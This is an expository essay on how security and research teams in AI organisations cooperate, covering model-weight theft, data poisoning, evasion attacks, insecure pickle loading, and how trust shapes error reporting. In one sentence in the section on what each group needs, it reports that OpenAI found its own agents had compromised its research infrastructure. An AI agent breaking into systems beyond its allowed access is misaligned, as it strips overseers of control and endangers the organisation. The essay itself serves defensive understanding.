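# Working relationships between security teams and research teams in AI organisations

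## Who the security and research groups are and what they need from each other

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) models employ a security team and a research team that work on the same machines. The security team protects the organisation's systems, data and models from theft, tampering and misuse. It decides who can log in to what, watches for intrusions, looks for weaknesses and responds when something goes wrong. The research team designs, trains and evaluates the models. It includes researchers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers, and spends much of its time on experiments that never become products.

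Either group can spoil the other's work. A researcher who copies a model to an unsecured server exposes a very expensive asset to theft, and a badly written access rule can leave expensive computers idle for a week. How well the groups work together depends partly on tooling, meaning the software and technical controls that security staff use, such as scanners, access systems and monitoring. It also depends on trust, meaning a willingness to rely on people who could harm you.

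### One training run, from data to evaluation

A model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function that training adjusts. The weights are useless until they are trained, and the trained weights contain nearly everything the organisation paid for. Anyone who copies them has the model and can run it without the owner's permission or safeguards.

Security staff usually sort harms under three headings: confidentiality (who can read something), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether it works when people need it). The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* applies these headings to training data, prompts and models as well as ordinary software, and they are a useful guide to what can go wrong in a run.

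A training run begins with data. Researchers and data engineers gather text, images or recordings from the web, licensed collections and users, and they often pay contractors to label them. Some of this material is private, so a leak is harmful. Tampering is harder to notice than a leak. In a poisoning attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the finished model makes mistakes, either in general or on one input of the attacker's choosing. The attacker can do this without breaking into anything. The chapter's running example is an image-sharing site with a model that detects violent pictures. A user who wants a certain harmless picture taken down uploads a few similar ones and reports them as violent, and the next version of the model may then remove the target picture. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them.

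Researchers also write the code that cleans the data, defines the model and controls the training, and they build on open-source libraries that outsiders maintain. A library that has been tampered with runs with all the permissions of the researcher who installed it. The researchers' code contains methods that competitors would like to have. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* lists such "algorithmic secrets" alongside model weights among the things the company must protect.

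To launch the run, a researcher needs a computing cluster (many linked machines with specialised chips) and credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove the researcher's identity to the cluster). Infrastructure engineers keep the cluster running, and security staff set the rules for credentials. A thief with a researcher's key can read whatever that researcher can read, or use the cluster's chips.

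During a training run, the cluster saves copies of the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste the work. Each copy is a working, though unfinished, model. Anyone with read access to the storage can take a copy, and anyone with write access can swap one for another. Locking the weights away would prevent this, but it would also end the research. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* says that researchers must have weights on research infrastructure to develop new models, so attackers can target that infrastructure and the credentials for it.

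Evaluation comes last, although in practice researchers test a model throughout. They load the weights, give the model questions and tasks, and score the results. They handle test answers, which lose their value if they leak into the training data, and sometimes dangerous outputs, for instance when they check whether a model can break into computers. They may also check how easily someone could fool it. In an evasion attack the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input. Given an input *x* and a model *f*, the attacker searches for a change *δ*, too small for a person to notice, that produces the output *o* the attacker wants:

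*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *o*

Such changes exist because a trained model only approximates the line between, say, violent and harmless pictures, and the approximation is wrong in some places. An attacker who can see the model's internals can find these changes much faster, so stolen weights make later attacks on the same model easier.

AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out many-step tasks on a computer, now do part of this work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their estimated success rate was 79%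 at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

A researcher in such an organisation often supervises several agents at once, setting their tasks and stepping in when they go wrong. Researchers probably type less code by hand as a result, but OpenAI reports that they contribute code faster than before. The agents also add to the access that security staff have to track. An agent that launches an experiment needs access to the code and the cluster, and it can misuse that access much as a person can.

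### Companies that apply models and laboratories that train them

The run described above is on the scale of a frontier laboratory, a company that trains the most capable models of its day. Many more organisations apply models than train them at that scale. The image-sharing site is a typical example. It trains one modest classifier of its own and uses a large language model to read any text in the pictures. Its data scientists and security staff worry about users' private posts, about who can change the model in production, and about people who misuse the report button. They would rather keep the classifier secret, since a copy would help people evade it, but the company's business does not depend on that secrecy.

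Frontier laboratories rank their security concerns differently. OpenAI describes unreleased weights as paramount among the assets in its research environment, and Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, wrote a full report on securing model weights. The people who work with the weights every day are often the ones who could most easily take them. In a description of its security for partner countries, OpenAI lists insider threats alongside supply-chain and physical ones, and commits to continuous oversight of all staff with access to its models. A laboratory's security team therefore both serves the researchers and watches them, which puts it in a more awkward position than its counterpart at the image-sharing site.

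### The routine that security teams built for software

Security teams had methods for working with software developers long before most of them worked with model researchers. Much of the method comes from Microsoft. Steve Lipner, who helped design it, recalled in a talk (Lipner, 2010) that the company's early effort was three program managers assigned to review Windows. Then, in July 2001, the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) attributes the worm's spread to an error in a single line of code.

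In early 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to hunt for flaws. A Microsoft interviewee told the developer site DevX that about four people trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in ten sessions in a room that held 950.

That emergency led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks attached to each phase of building a software product. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how a product team asks the central security team for an adviser when it starts planning. The adviser, whom Microsoft called the "security buddy", stays with the product until release.

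During design, the product team writes a threat model, which describes what the team has to protect, from whom, and how an attack could happen. Working through the software component by component, the team lists the assets, the interfaces through which someone could reach them, the possible harm to each asset and how likely that harm is. It then picks countermeasures. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process.

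Once developers start writing code, they check it in two ways. In code review, trained colleagues read it for mistakes. Developers also use automated tools. Static analysis examines the code for known kinds of error without running it, and fuzzing feeds the program malformed inputs to see what breaks. Many companies now build these tools into the pipeline that carries code from the developer's machine to the customer, so that they run on every change.

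The central security team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the product is finished. It works independently of the developers and advises whether the software is ready for customers. When someone reports a flaw after release, the company issues a patch to replace the faulty code, then tries to find out why the earlier steps missed it.

Many organisations also use a red team, a group authorised to attack its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, developers estimate how much damage an attack would do when they write a threat model, while an independent red team helps to show how likely the attack is to succeed.

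### Which steps have no counterpart in an experiment

Threat modelling is fairly easy to apply to research. The asset might be a saved copy of the weights, and the interfaces might be the storage system and a researcher's key. Red teaming can also be applied to research. Colleagues can review research code if they have time, but they have little chance to review a script that someone writes and discards within a few days.

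Automated code scanning is only partly useful for machine learning systems. A scanner can check the training code, but the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, which contain no code to scan. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had hardly explored static analysis for attacks on models, and that there was no equivalent of the public register that gives each software flaw a number and a severity score.

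The Final Security Review is a worse fit. It assumes a product with a finishing date and code that has nearly stopped changing, and an experiment has neither. It also comes too late, because a model is worth stealing as soon as the cluster saves a good copy of the weights, perhaps months before anyone discusses a release. With ordinary software, a check just before release makes sense because the main danger starts when customers install it.

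Patching has no real counterpart for AI models. Microsoft could fix the fault behind Code Red by correcting a line of code, but a poisoned model has no such line to correct. Researchers have to find the bad data and train again, or train further and hope the behaviour goes away.

Companies have begun to adapt. Microsoft (2026) has extended the SDL to AI, arguing that model updates and new tools outpace traditional reviews and that training data and weights need the same protection as source code. Its additions include threat modelling for AI workflows and a process for publishing models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to a release review within research. The company wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training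 strengthens whatever succeeded. This would put the review in the middle of the research, where the weights already are. OpenAI says it is still working towards the full version, a rigorous argument from evidence about the risks.

### What each group needs from the other

Researchers need access that is both safe and sufficient. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of its research infrastructure that their workloads vary a great deal and change quickly. A fixed list of permissions therefore soon goes out of date. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes one remedy, a system that grants researchers only the access a task requires, and only for a limited time.

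Researchers also need quick answers. A developer whose release is months away can wait a few days for a ruling on a design, but a researcher may have a cluster reserved for tonight. Lipner and Howard made timely and authoritative answers part of the security adviser's job, and such answers matter even more in research. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stricter security for its research environments had been very expensive and had delayed frontier research.

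Security staff need to hear about experiments early. Under the SDL, they learn of a product when its team asks for an adviser, but experiments have no equivalent step unless someone creates one. Security staff also need enough detail about each experiment to judge it. When OpenAI restored its research systems after the security incident that prompted the stricter rules, it had to review the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely run, which requires knowing what each workload is for. Lipner and Howard had already concluded that a security team must be available throughout development, and that developers must trust it with sensitive technical and business information.

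Agents may be making this harder. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical-support channels because agents now solve many of their problems. It also noted that one support team had stopped holding office hours. The questions were about infrastructure, not security, but each one had given someone outside the research team a chance to hear what an experiment was doing.

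Finally, security staff need to know when a model behaves oddly. Strange answers to one narrow kind of question may mean only that the model needs more training, or they may be a sign of poisoned data. An agent that probes a system it has no reason to touch may be confused, or it may be breaking in. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Researchers are most likely to see such behaviour first because they read the outputs. Security staff have the access logs and can check whether anything else happened on the same machine around the same time.

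## Why security teams know software developers better than model researchers

In many companies, security staff and researchers are not already in touch, so they cannot discuss a strange output with each other. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why companies so rarely defend their models against attack. One, a manager who builds models for a bank, had never worked on a project with the security team and said the two groups "live in two different sets of worlds".

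The interviewers recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute conversation. They left security out of the advertisement to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The participants lived on five continents and worked on problems as different as postal forecasting and military intelligence.

Three years earlier, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft had interviewed whoever was in charge of building models and whoever was responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care. All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle for ordinary software, but 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

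The contrast with software developers is one of degree. Mink and colleagues cite an earlier survey of app developers in which fewer than a quarter had access to a security expert. But many developers at least know from routine when to look for one.

### Teams that rarely meet

Researchers learn a great deal from their colleagues. The people Mink et al. interviewed said that co-workers told them which papers to read and which tools to try. Many of their companies also ran hackathons or lunchtime talks to spread ideas between teams, but no participant recalled anyone from the security team taking part. One data engineer said that nobody had ever given a lunchtime talk on security.

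The people who built the models often knew little about each other's work either. Data engineers did not know what models their data would feed, and data scientists did not know how the data had been collected or checked. This matters for poisoning because the attacker acts when the company gathers data, but the damage may appear only once the model is in use. Several participants assumed that their data was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client. A security engineer writing a threat model for such a system would have to consult several teams to learn how it worked.

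Separate reporting lines probably contribute to the distance. A head of security and a head of data science often answer to different executives, who judge them on different results. Neither study recorded who reported to whom. Siva Kumar and colleagues found organisations in which the developer and the security person were on the same team, or were the same person, but did not compare those organisations with the rest. The isolation that Mink and colleagues found may be somewhat exaggerated, since people who take freelance work may see less of a company's security staff than permanent employees do.

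Some of the distance may come from what researchers think of security staff. ISACA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Challenges*, a 2025 commentary from an association for IT auditors and security professionals, argues that security staff miss important decisions about AI partly because others think they lack the skills to contribute. This is opinion, but the Microsoft interviews lend it some support. Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular libraries for building models, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, already resisted attacks on models because large companies had released them. The same assumption would be reasonable for ordinary software.

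### Responsibility that belongs to nobody

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, one participant replied that there was "no person as such", and another said that nobody at their companies cared. Only one of the 21 participants worked somewhere with a team dedicated to attacks on models. Without such a team, some participants did a little of the work themselves. One removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others kept to their assigned tasks and suggested that protecting models was the job of the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company.

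*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports similar answers from European start-ups. The researchers asked 15 people to draw their machine-learning systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Four said that attacks on models were somebody else's concern, such as another team's or the client's. Some organisations in the Microsoft study left the responsibility to the cloud companies whose ready-made models they rented.

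The belief that security is a separate profession makes this easier. One data engineer told Mink and colleagues, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Several participants knew that they had to keep their training data private, but had never considered that the model itself could leak it. The bank manager felt safe because the security team would be the first line of defence. But the bank's clients could query its models, and a dishonest client can sometimes extract training data from the outputs without breaking into anything. The security team's ordinary defences would not stop this, so each group could leave the problem to the other.

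More organisations may now have made someone responsible for protecting AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals from summer 2025, in which 53% said that security teams led the protection of AI in their organisations. Google paid for the survey and helped to write the questions, and the respondents were mostly describing their own side of the company. Their concerns were also rather traditional. Asked for their top security concern, 52% named data exposure, 12% damage to a model's integrity and 10% data poisoning. Security teams may therefore have taken on the protection of AI without greatly changing what they look for.

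It is less clear who would take the blame if an AI system caused harm. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, from 2026, 28% of respondents named the board or senior executives, 18% the head of technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know. The two surveys asked different questions, and a security team can do the daily work of protection even if nobody has agreed who is responsible for a failure.

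### Rewards for speed and accuracy

Even a researcher who accepts responsibility needs time to act on it. A data engineer told Mink and colleagues that projects had to fit into very short periods, with "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". Another participant, who worked for a defence agency, estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year.

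Some defences also make models worse at their main job. The most reliable ones are certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. For a given input *x*, a certified defence might guarantee that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*)

for every change *δ* below a chosen size, so that no attacker can alter the output with a change that small. The price is often lower accuracy, a larger model or both. An analyst told Mink and colleagues that a bank would refuse to pay it, because less accurate predictions lose money, and that the security staff would have to adapt instead of the modellers. Other participants thought customers would accept some loss of accuracy if the threat was serious enough.

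Company goals are another reason security teams know software developers better. When Bieringer and colleagues asked participants what their companies checked for in a model, 13 of 14 listed performance and six listed security. Software developers also face deadlines, but fixing a bug in a program's memory handling rarely makes the program worse at what customers bought it for, so a security engineer has an easier case to make to them.

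### Notebooks, saved models and flaws without a patch

Much research code is in notebooks, documents that mix code with text, charts and results. A researcher can run one piece of a notebook, look at the output, change a line and run it again. This is convenient for experiments but awkward for security tools designed for ordinary program files.

In 2023, NVIDIA's AI red team examined how people write such code. It scanned about 3.5 million notebooks and Python files from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. The files had run on the site between April 2020 and August 2023. The team used one tool to search for passwords and keys, and another, Semgrep, to find risky patterns in the code. Semgrep could not read notebooks, so the team converted them first.

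The search found more than 140 different credentials that still worked, for services including OpenAI and Amazon's cloud. That is a small number for so many files, but the count excludes credentials that no longer worked or were of a kind the tool could not check.

Insecure ways of loading saved files were much more common. Python's built-in pickle module can save almost any object, including a trained model, to a file. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it, so a researcher who opens a downloaded model may be running a stranger's program. Safer formats exist, such as ONNX, which describes a model in a standard way, but the Kaggle code imported pickle almost 5,000 times and ONNX nine times. The team also found more than 45,000 places where the code loaded pickle files through other popular libraries that use pickle internally.

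The team also found no sign that anyone had tested a model against attacks, as none of the common libraries for doing so appeared in the code. The team suggested that researchers put quick experiments first and do not see themselves as targets, because they usually do not run services for customers.

The red team acknowledged weaknesses in its analysis. All the files came from one website, which rewards accuracy and speed and runs the code in temporary, isolated environments. Only some of the risky patterns were likely to be exploitable, and the results depended on which rules the tools contained. The team found no case of someone loading a saved object from a source that an attacker could easily hijack. However, it found the same kinds of problem, including exposed credentials, in more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub, so bad habits are probably not confined to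 competitions.

Safer habits have been slow to spread since then. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) looked at safetensors, a file format designed as a safer alternative to pickle. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, built a tool that converts a model to the new format and sends its owner a request to accept the change. Owners had not merged 83.5% of these requests. Some may have abandoned their projects or never seen the request. But developers who discussed the format online showed that they knew and worried about pickle's dangers.

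Unfamiliar tools also make it hard for security staff to monitor activity. On an ordinary server, the operating system records events such as a new program starting and sends the records to a central system, where analysts look for anything unusual. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machine-learning environments were "illegible" to analysts, who had no comparable records of what a model was doing. They recommended that developers identify the important events in their systems and send records of them to the same central system.

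When an analyst does find a flaw in a model, there may be no patch to ask for. In 2016, for example, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. A company cannot easily do this with a model that already runs on its customers' devices. Siva Kumar and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had a clear way to check whether a repaired model worked as well as the old one and no longer had the flaw.

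The difference between fixing software and fixing models probably affects working relationships as well as the repairs. Microsoft and other software companies release patches on scheduled Tuesdays, and each patch gives security staff and developers a reason to talk about a numbered flaw in a particular piece of code, with a date by which someone should fix it. A security engineer who tells a researcher that a model is open to evasion attacks has much less specific information to offer, and may be asking for weeks of experiments that end in a less accurate model.

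### Whether researchers simply lack knowledge

A simpler explanation is that researchers have never learned about attacks on models, in which case a good course might solve most of the problem. Only five of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had not heard of it, and some of the others misunderstood it. One engineer, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to create a misleading input. In fact, an attacker could work one out by sending queries and studying the answers.

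Larger surveys found much the same. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Of these, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about attacks on models. An earlier survey of 83 practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of security overall.

People who know about the attacks also tend to worry about them more. Grosse and colleagues found this in their survey, where people who knew about adversarial machine learning also tended to work at organisations with more protective measures. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared the backgrounds of 12 professionals with their concern about attacks. Education or work experience in security was significantly associated with greater concern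 (*p* = 0.017 and 0.035), but education or experience in machine learning was not (*p* = 0.101 and 0.056).

This last result is weak evidence. The researchers recruited some of the 12 professionals at a conference for women in cybersecurity in 2023, so the answers may be older than the paper. With so few people, one different answer could have moved a result across the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The professionals also thought security practices would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance, which fits the complaints Mink and colleagues had heard.

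People who know about attacks often do nothing about them, which weakens the knowledge explanation. More than half of the 21 people in the study by Mink and colleagues had heard of attacks on models, yet only one had put a defence in place. The developers who discussed pickle knew that it was dangerous. NVIDIA's team noted that the Kaggle authors it studied had public warnings and fairly convenient security tools, but used insecure methods anyway. However, people who have heard of an attack may not know how to stop it. Three of the participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues had come across the subject at university, and none of them could describe a specific defence.

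Some of the ignorance results from how companies organise the work. Machine learning changes so fast that nobody can follow all of it, and participants mostly learned what a project, a degree or a compulsory course required. Clients and managers rarely asked for protection against attacks on models, and the security courses that companies required covered passwords and phishing. After the interviewers explained the attacks, several participants wanted to learn more, but others still thought the subject was outside their field.

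Researchers may also think attacks are too rare to worry about. About half of the people surveyed by Grosse and colleagues thought an attack on their AI systems was unlikely in the next year. Only 17.3% had ever seen someone get around one of these systems. Five people described something recognisably an attack on a model, and two of them doubted that it was deliberate. Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an incident, expected one or had used machine learning for longer, but their size made no significant difference. A security analyst in the Microsoft study likewise called attacks on models "futuristic" and said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware.

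That judgement would be more convincing if people were looking for attacks, but none of the 21 participants in the study by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for them. A cybersecurity practitioner told Bieringer and colleagues that ordinary criminals were already exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit fraud, probably without having heard of adversarial machine learning.

Lack of knowledge is therefore an obstacle, but a weak explanation on its own. Training would probably help most where someone already has the time and responsibility to apply it. None of these studies tested this, for instance by comparing teams given training with teams given a security colleague and a few spare days.

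### How far this applies to frontier laboratories

Most of the people in these studies did not work at frontier laboratories. Only two of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft study built their machine-learning systems from scratch, and the start-ups that Bieringer and colleagues studied had fewer than 200 employees each. The researchers also approached two large multinational companies, but both refused to take part after assessing the risks.

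A frontier laboratory can afford specialists who would be too expensive for a small company, and its staff can hardly overlook the value of its model weights. But its researchers work under intense pressure to move quickly. The obstacles found elsewhere could plausibly arise there too, though their relative importance may be quite different.

The limited evidence from these laboratories is mostly anecdotal. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. Gladstone described staff taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. It would not name the laboratories involved. Google DeepMind said that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment.

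Gladstone relayed an insider's story about a security official at an unnamed laboratory, who told an AI worker that the laboratory was not concerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling its own had appeared. This is poor reasoning, since a thief need not publish the results of a stolen model. The story is second-hand and dates from 2024, but if it is accurate, the gap in security knowledge was on the security team.

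## How trust affects what gets reported and adopted

A researcher who knows about attacks on models and has time to look for them must still decide whether to tell the security team when she finds something odd. Her decision depends partly on how she expects the team to respond. A security engineer might thank her and check the access logs, or he might stop her experiment and write to her manager. If she has seen the latter happen to a colleague, she may well keep what she finds to herself.

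### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, even when you cannot monitor or control what that party does. The party can be a person, a group or a whole organisation. The paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is a judgement about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. *Justice, Trust, and Trustworthiness* (Colquitt and Rodell) uses the same distinction to study how employees see their supervisors. A security team may deserve trust but not have it, for instance because the researchers have never met anyone on the team.

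Ability is competence in a particular field. Suppose a security engineer wants to cut a training cluster off from the internet, and a researcher asks how her jobs will then fetch their data. She has a reason to consult him again if he can suggest a local copy that the cluster can read, but she will probably avoid him if he didn't know that the jobs fetched data at all. He depends on her ability too, for example when she assures him that a model's gibberish is normal early in training.

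Benevolence is the wish to do the other party good. If a researcher needs access to a dataset before a weekend run but her request lacks a signature, a benevolent security engineer phones her and sorts it out that afternoon, although he could correctly reject the form. Researchers can show benevolence too. Gordon Shotwell, lead data scientist at the fraud-detection company Socure, advised data scientists to speak up for security projects at risk of being put off for more urgent work (RStudio, 2021).

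Integrity means keeping to principles that the other party finds acceptable. A security engineer might promise researchers that he will use the logs from their laptops only to investigate intrusions. If a manager later quotes those logs in a performance review, the researchers have good reason to doubt the engineer's next promise, however skilled he is. Shotwell made a similar point about his own side, that security staff come to rely on data scientists who carry out the improvements they agreed to.

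Which of the three qualities matters most depends on the situation. Ability matters most when someone has to judge whether a downloaded model file is malicious. It matters less when a researcher has to admit that she leaked a password, because cancelling a password takes little skill and her main worry is how people will treat her. People also revise their judgement of someone each time they depend on that person and see how it turns out.

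### What people do when they trust each other

Telling a security team about a mistake is mostly voluntary, because the person who made it may be the only one who knows. Suppose a researcher publishes a notebook and realises an hour later that it contains a working key to the company's cloud storage. If she tells the security team at once, they can cancel the key within minutes and check whether anyone has used it. If she expects blame, she may delete the notebook and tell no one. But someone may already have copied the key, which will work until the security team cancels it.

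Trust also affects when people ask for advice. A researcher who plans to use data from an unfamiliar website can easily choose another source before training starts, but afterwards she may have to train the model again. Asking early means showing an unfinished plan to someone who might forbid it. Software engineers can be just as reluctant. DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, a survey of software professionals by a Google research programme, quotes an engineer who had never had the company's security team review their code and said, "I avoid them usually."

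Researchers sometimes have to accept a control whose justification they cannot check. For example, security staff may receive a confidential warning about a software library and tell everyone to stop using it without being able to explain why. If researchers doubt the security team's competence, they may suspect the rule is overcautious and look for a way around it, as people also do when a control takes too much of their time. Security staff have a similar problem when a researcher insists that an experiment needs unusual access, since they often cannot judge the science.

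Security and research teams have to share unfinished work with each other. A security engineer can write a useful threat model for an experiment only if the researcher tells him what she is trying to do, including the parts that may fail. He may in turn have to tell her about a weakness he has not yet fixed. Either could embarrass the other by repeating what they heard.

### Error reporting in hospitals

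Some of the best evidence on trust and reporting comes from hospitals. In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a team at Harvard that was measuring how often hospital staff made mistakes with drugs. Trained medical investigators counted the errors, and she separately surveyed nurses about their units' leadership and teamwork. She expected the better teams to make fewer errors.

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, across eight hospital units, detected error rates were higher where nurses rated their manager and their unit more highly. The association became slightly stronger when Edmondson controlled for severity of illness, so differences in how sick the patients were do not appear to explain it.

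She concluded that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. For example, a unit that makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them has 16 on record, while a unit that makes 40 and reports 10% has only four. A hospital director who looked only at the records would think the second unit was safer, although it made twice as many errors. A head of security could make the same mistake about a research group that never reports an incident.

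To test this explanation, another researcher, who did not know the survey results or the error counts, spent a couple of days in each unit watching the staff and interviewing nurses. He found that how openly people talked about mistakes varied widely and depended heavily on the nurse manager. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake there "was made to feel like a two-year-old". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff. The highest detected error rate was about ten times the lowest.

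Harvard Magazine also quoted Edmondson's view that the effect is a property of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of a whole organisation. If this is also true of AI organisations, a security team that one research group trusts may still have to earn the trust of other groups.

The study covered only eight units, and it found differences in detected errors, not in harm to patients. The nurses were also reporting to their own managers, whereas a researcher who reports a mistake to the security team is telling another department, which may have less reason to protect her.

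Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tested a broader version of the idea on 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, such as admitting an error or asking for help. It includes trust between colleagues but describes the team as a whole. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, sharing information and discussing errors. Learning behaviour accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance.

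Edmondson also measured whether teams believed they could do their work well. Once she took psychological safety into account, this confidence was not associated with learning behaviour. Skilled, confident researchers may therefore still keep quiet about their mistakes.

People also fail to report problems for reasons other than distrust. Edmondson and Anita Tucker later studied nurses at nine hospitals, all recommended for excellent nursing. The nurses used quick fixes for 93% of everyday failures, such as missing supplies, without telling anyone who might prevent them from happening again. They were busy, and their hospitals expected them to solve problems alone. A researcher with a cluster reserved for tonight might do the same, even if she trusted the security team completely.

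### Westrum's three types of culture

Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and health care, sorted organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* summarises his three types. In a pathological culture, people care most about power and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic culture, they care most about rules and departmental boundaries and neglect the messenger. In a generative culture, they focus on the work, share responsibility and investigate failures.

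Suppose a researcher discovers that every contractor can read the saved copies of a model's weights. In a pathological organisation, the head of security might save the finding for a meeting where it will embarrass the head of research. In a bureaucratic one, the researcher's report might wait for weeks while two departments argue over who owns the storage. In a generative one, the departments would fix the permissions together and then check the other clusters for the same fault.

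Westrum thought that good information answers the receiver's question, arrives in time and comes in a form the receiver can use. A researcher may report in time that "the model is acting strangely", but a security analyst also needs to know which account and machine were involved and roughly when it happened. Trust makes researchers more willing to report, but they may still need to learn what to include.

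Westrum's typology rests mainly on case studies, and he acknowledged that establishing a definitive link between culture and safety would take more research. For example, a 1986 study suggested that fewer patients died in intensive care units whose staff cooperated well, but a follow-up study did not confirm the result.

### Trust and the adoption of security practices

DORA used Westrum's typology of organisational culture in its 2022 survey to study which organisations adopt good security practices. Organisations with high-trust, low-blame cultures were 1.6 times as likely to have above-average adoption as those with low-trust, high-blame cultures. Culture predicted adoption better than any technical factor in the survey.

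A little over 1,350 people took part that year. The report's figure of 33,000 respondents is the total for eight years of surveys. DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and an online panel, and asked them to pass the survey on to others. Most worked in software development, operations or management, so the result is mainly about software teams and only indirectly about model researchers.

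The practices came from the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework, which aims to stop attackers from tampering with software while a company builds it. Respondents rated how well established each practice was on their main application. Of the respondents, 63% said that building software on a central system, never on a developer's own machine, was very or completely established, and 45% said the same of having two trusted people review every change.

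The survey also covered a second framework, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its main findings, DORA credits trusting cultures with greater adoption of both frameworks, but it notes in a footnote that respondents from these cultures were not more likely to agree with the SSDF questions. DORA suspected that the agree-or-disagree format had encouraged everyone to agree. This is plausible, but some of the SSDF questions, such as whether the development team included security roles, were closer to relations between teams than anything in SLSA. The 1.6 figure therefore applies to only one of the two frameworks, arguably the less relevant one.

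DORA measures trust rather indirectly, using Westrum's typology, which covers cooperation, blame and responsibility across an organisation. A company could score well on all of these while its security and research teams hardly knew each other.

Later DORA surveys support the general importance of culture but add little about security. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) found that teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organisational performance and made greater use of several technical practices, including automated testing of every code change. The tables for this analysis do not include security practices.

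DORA (2024) found that developers who trusted generative AI used it more. This finding is about trust in a tool rather than in colleagues, and the link between trust and use may be weaker than it sounds. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reported that 95% of respondents relied on AI, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. People evidently adopt some things they distrust if they are useful enough, and security controls might be among them. The 2025 report also concluded that the greatest returns on AI came from the surrounding organisation, including the quality of its internal platform, clear workflows and well-aligned teams. An internal platform is a kind of tooling, so this finding gives some support to both sides of the argument.

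### Whether the problem is as much social as technical

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on flaws in AI systems. The participants included security staff from industry, academics, lawyers and government officials. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the workshop's conclusions and suggests that the problems "may be as much social as they are technological".

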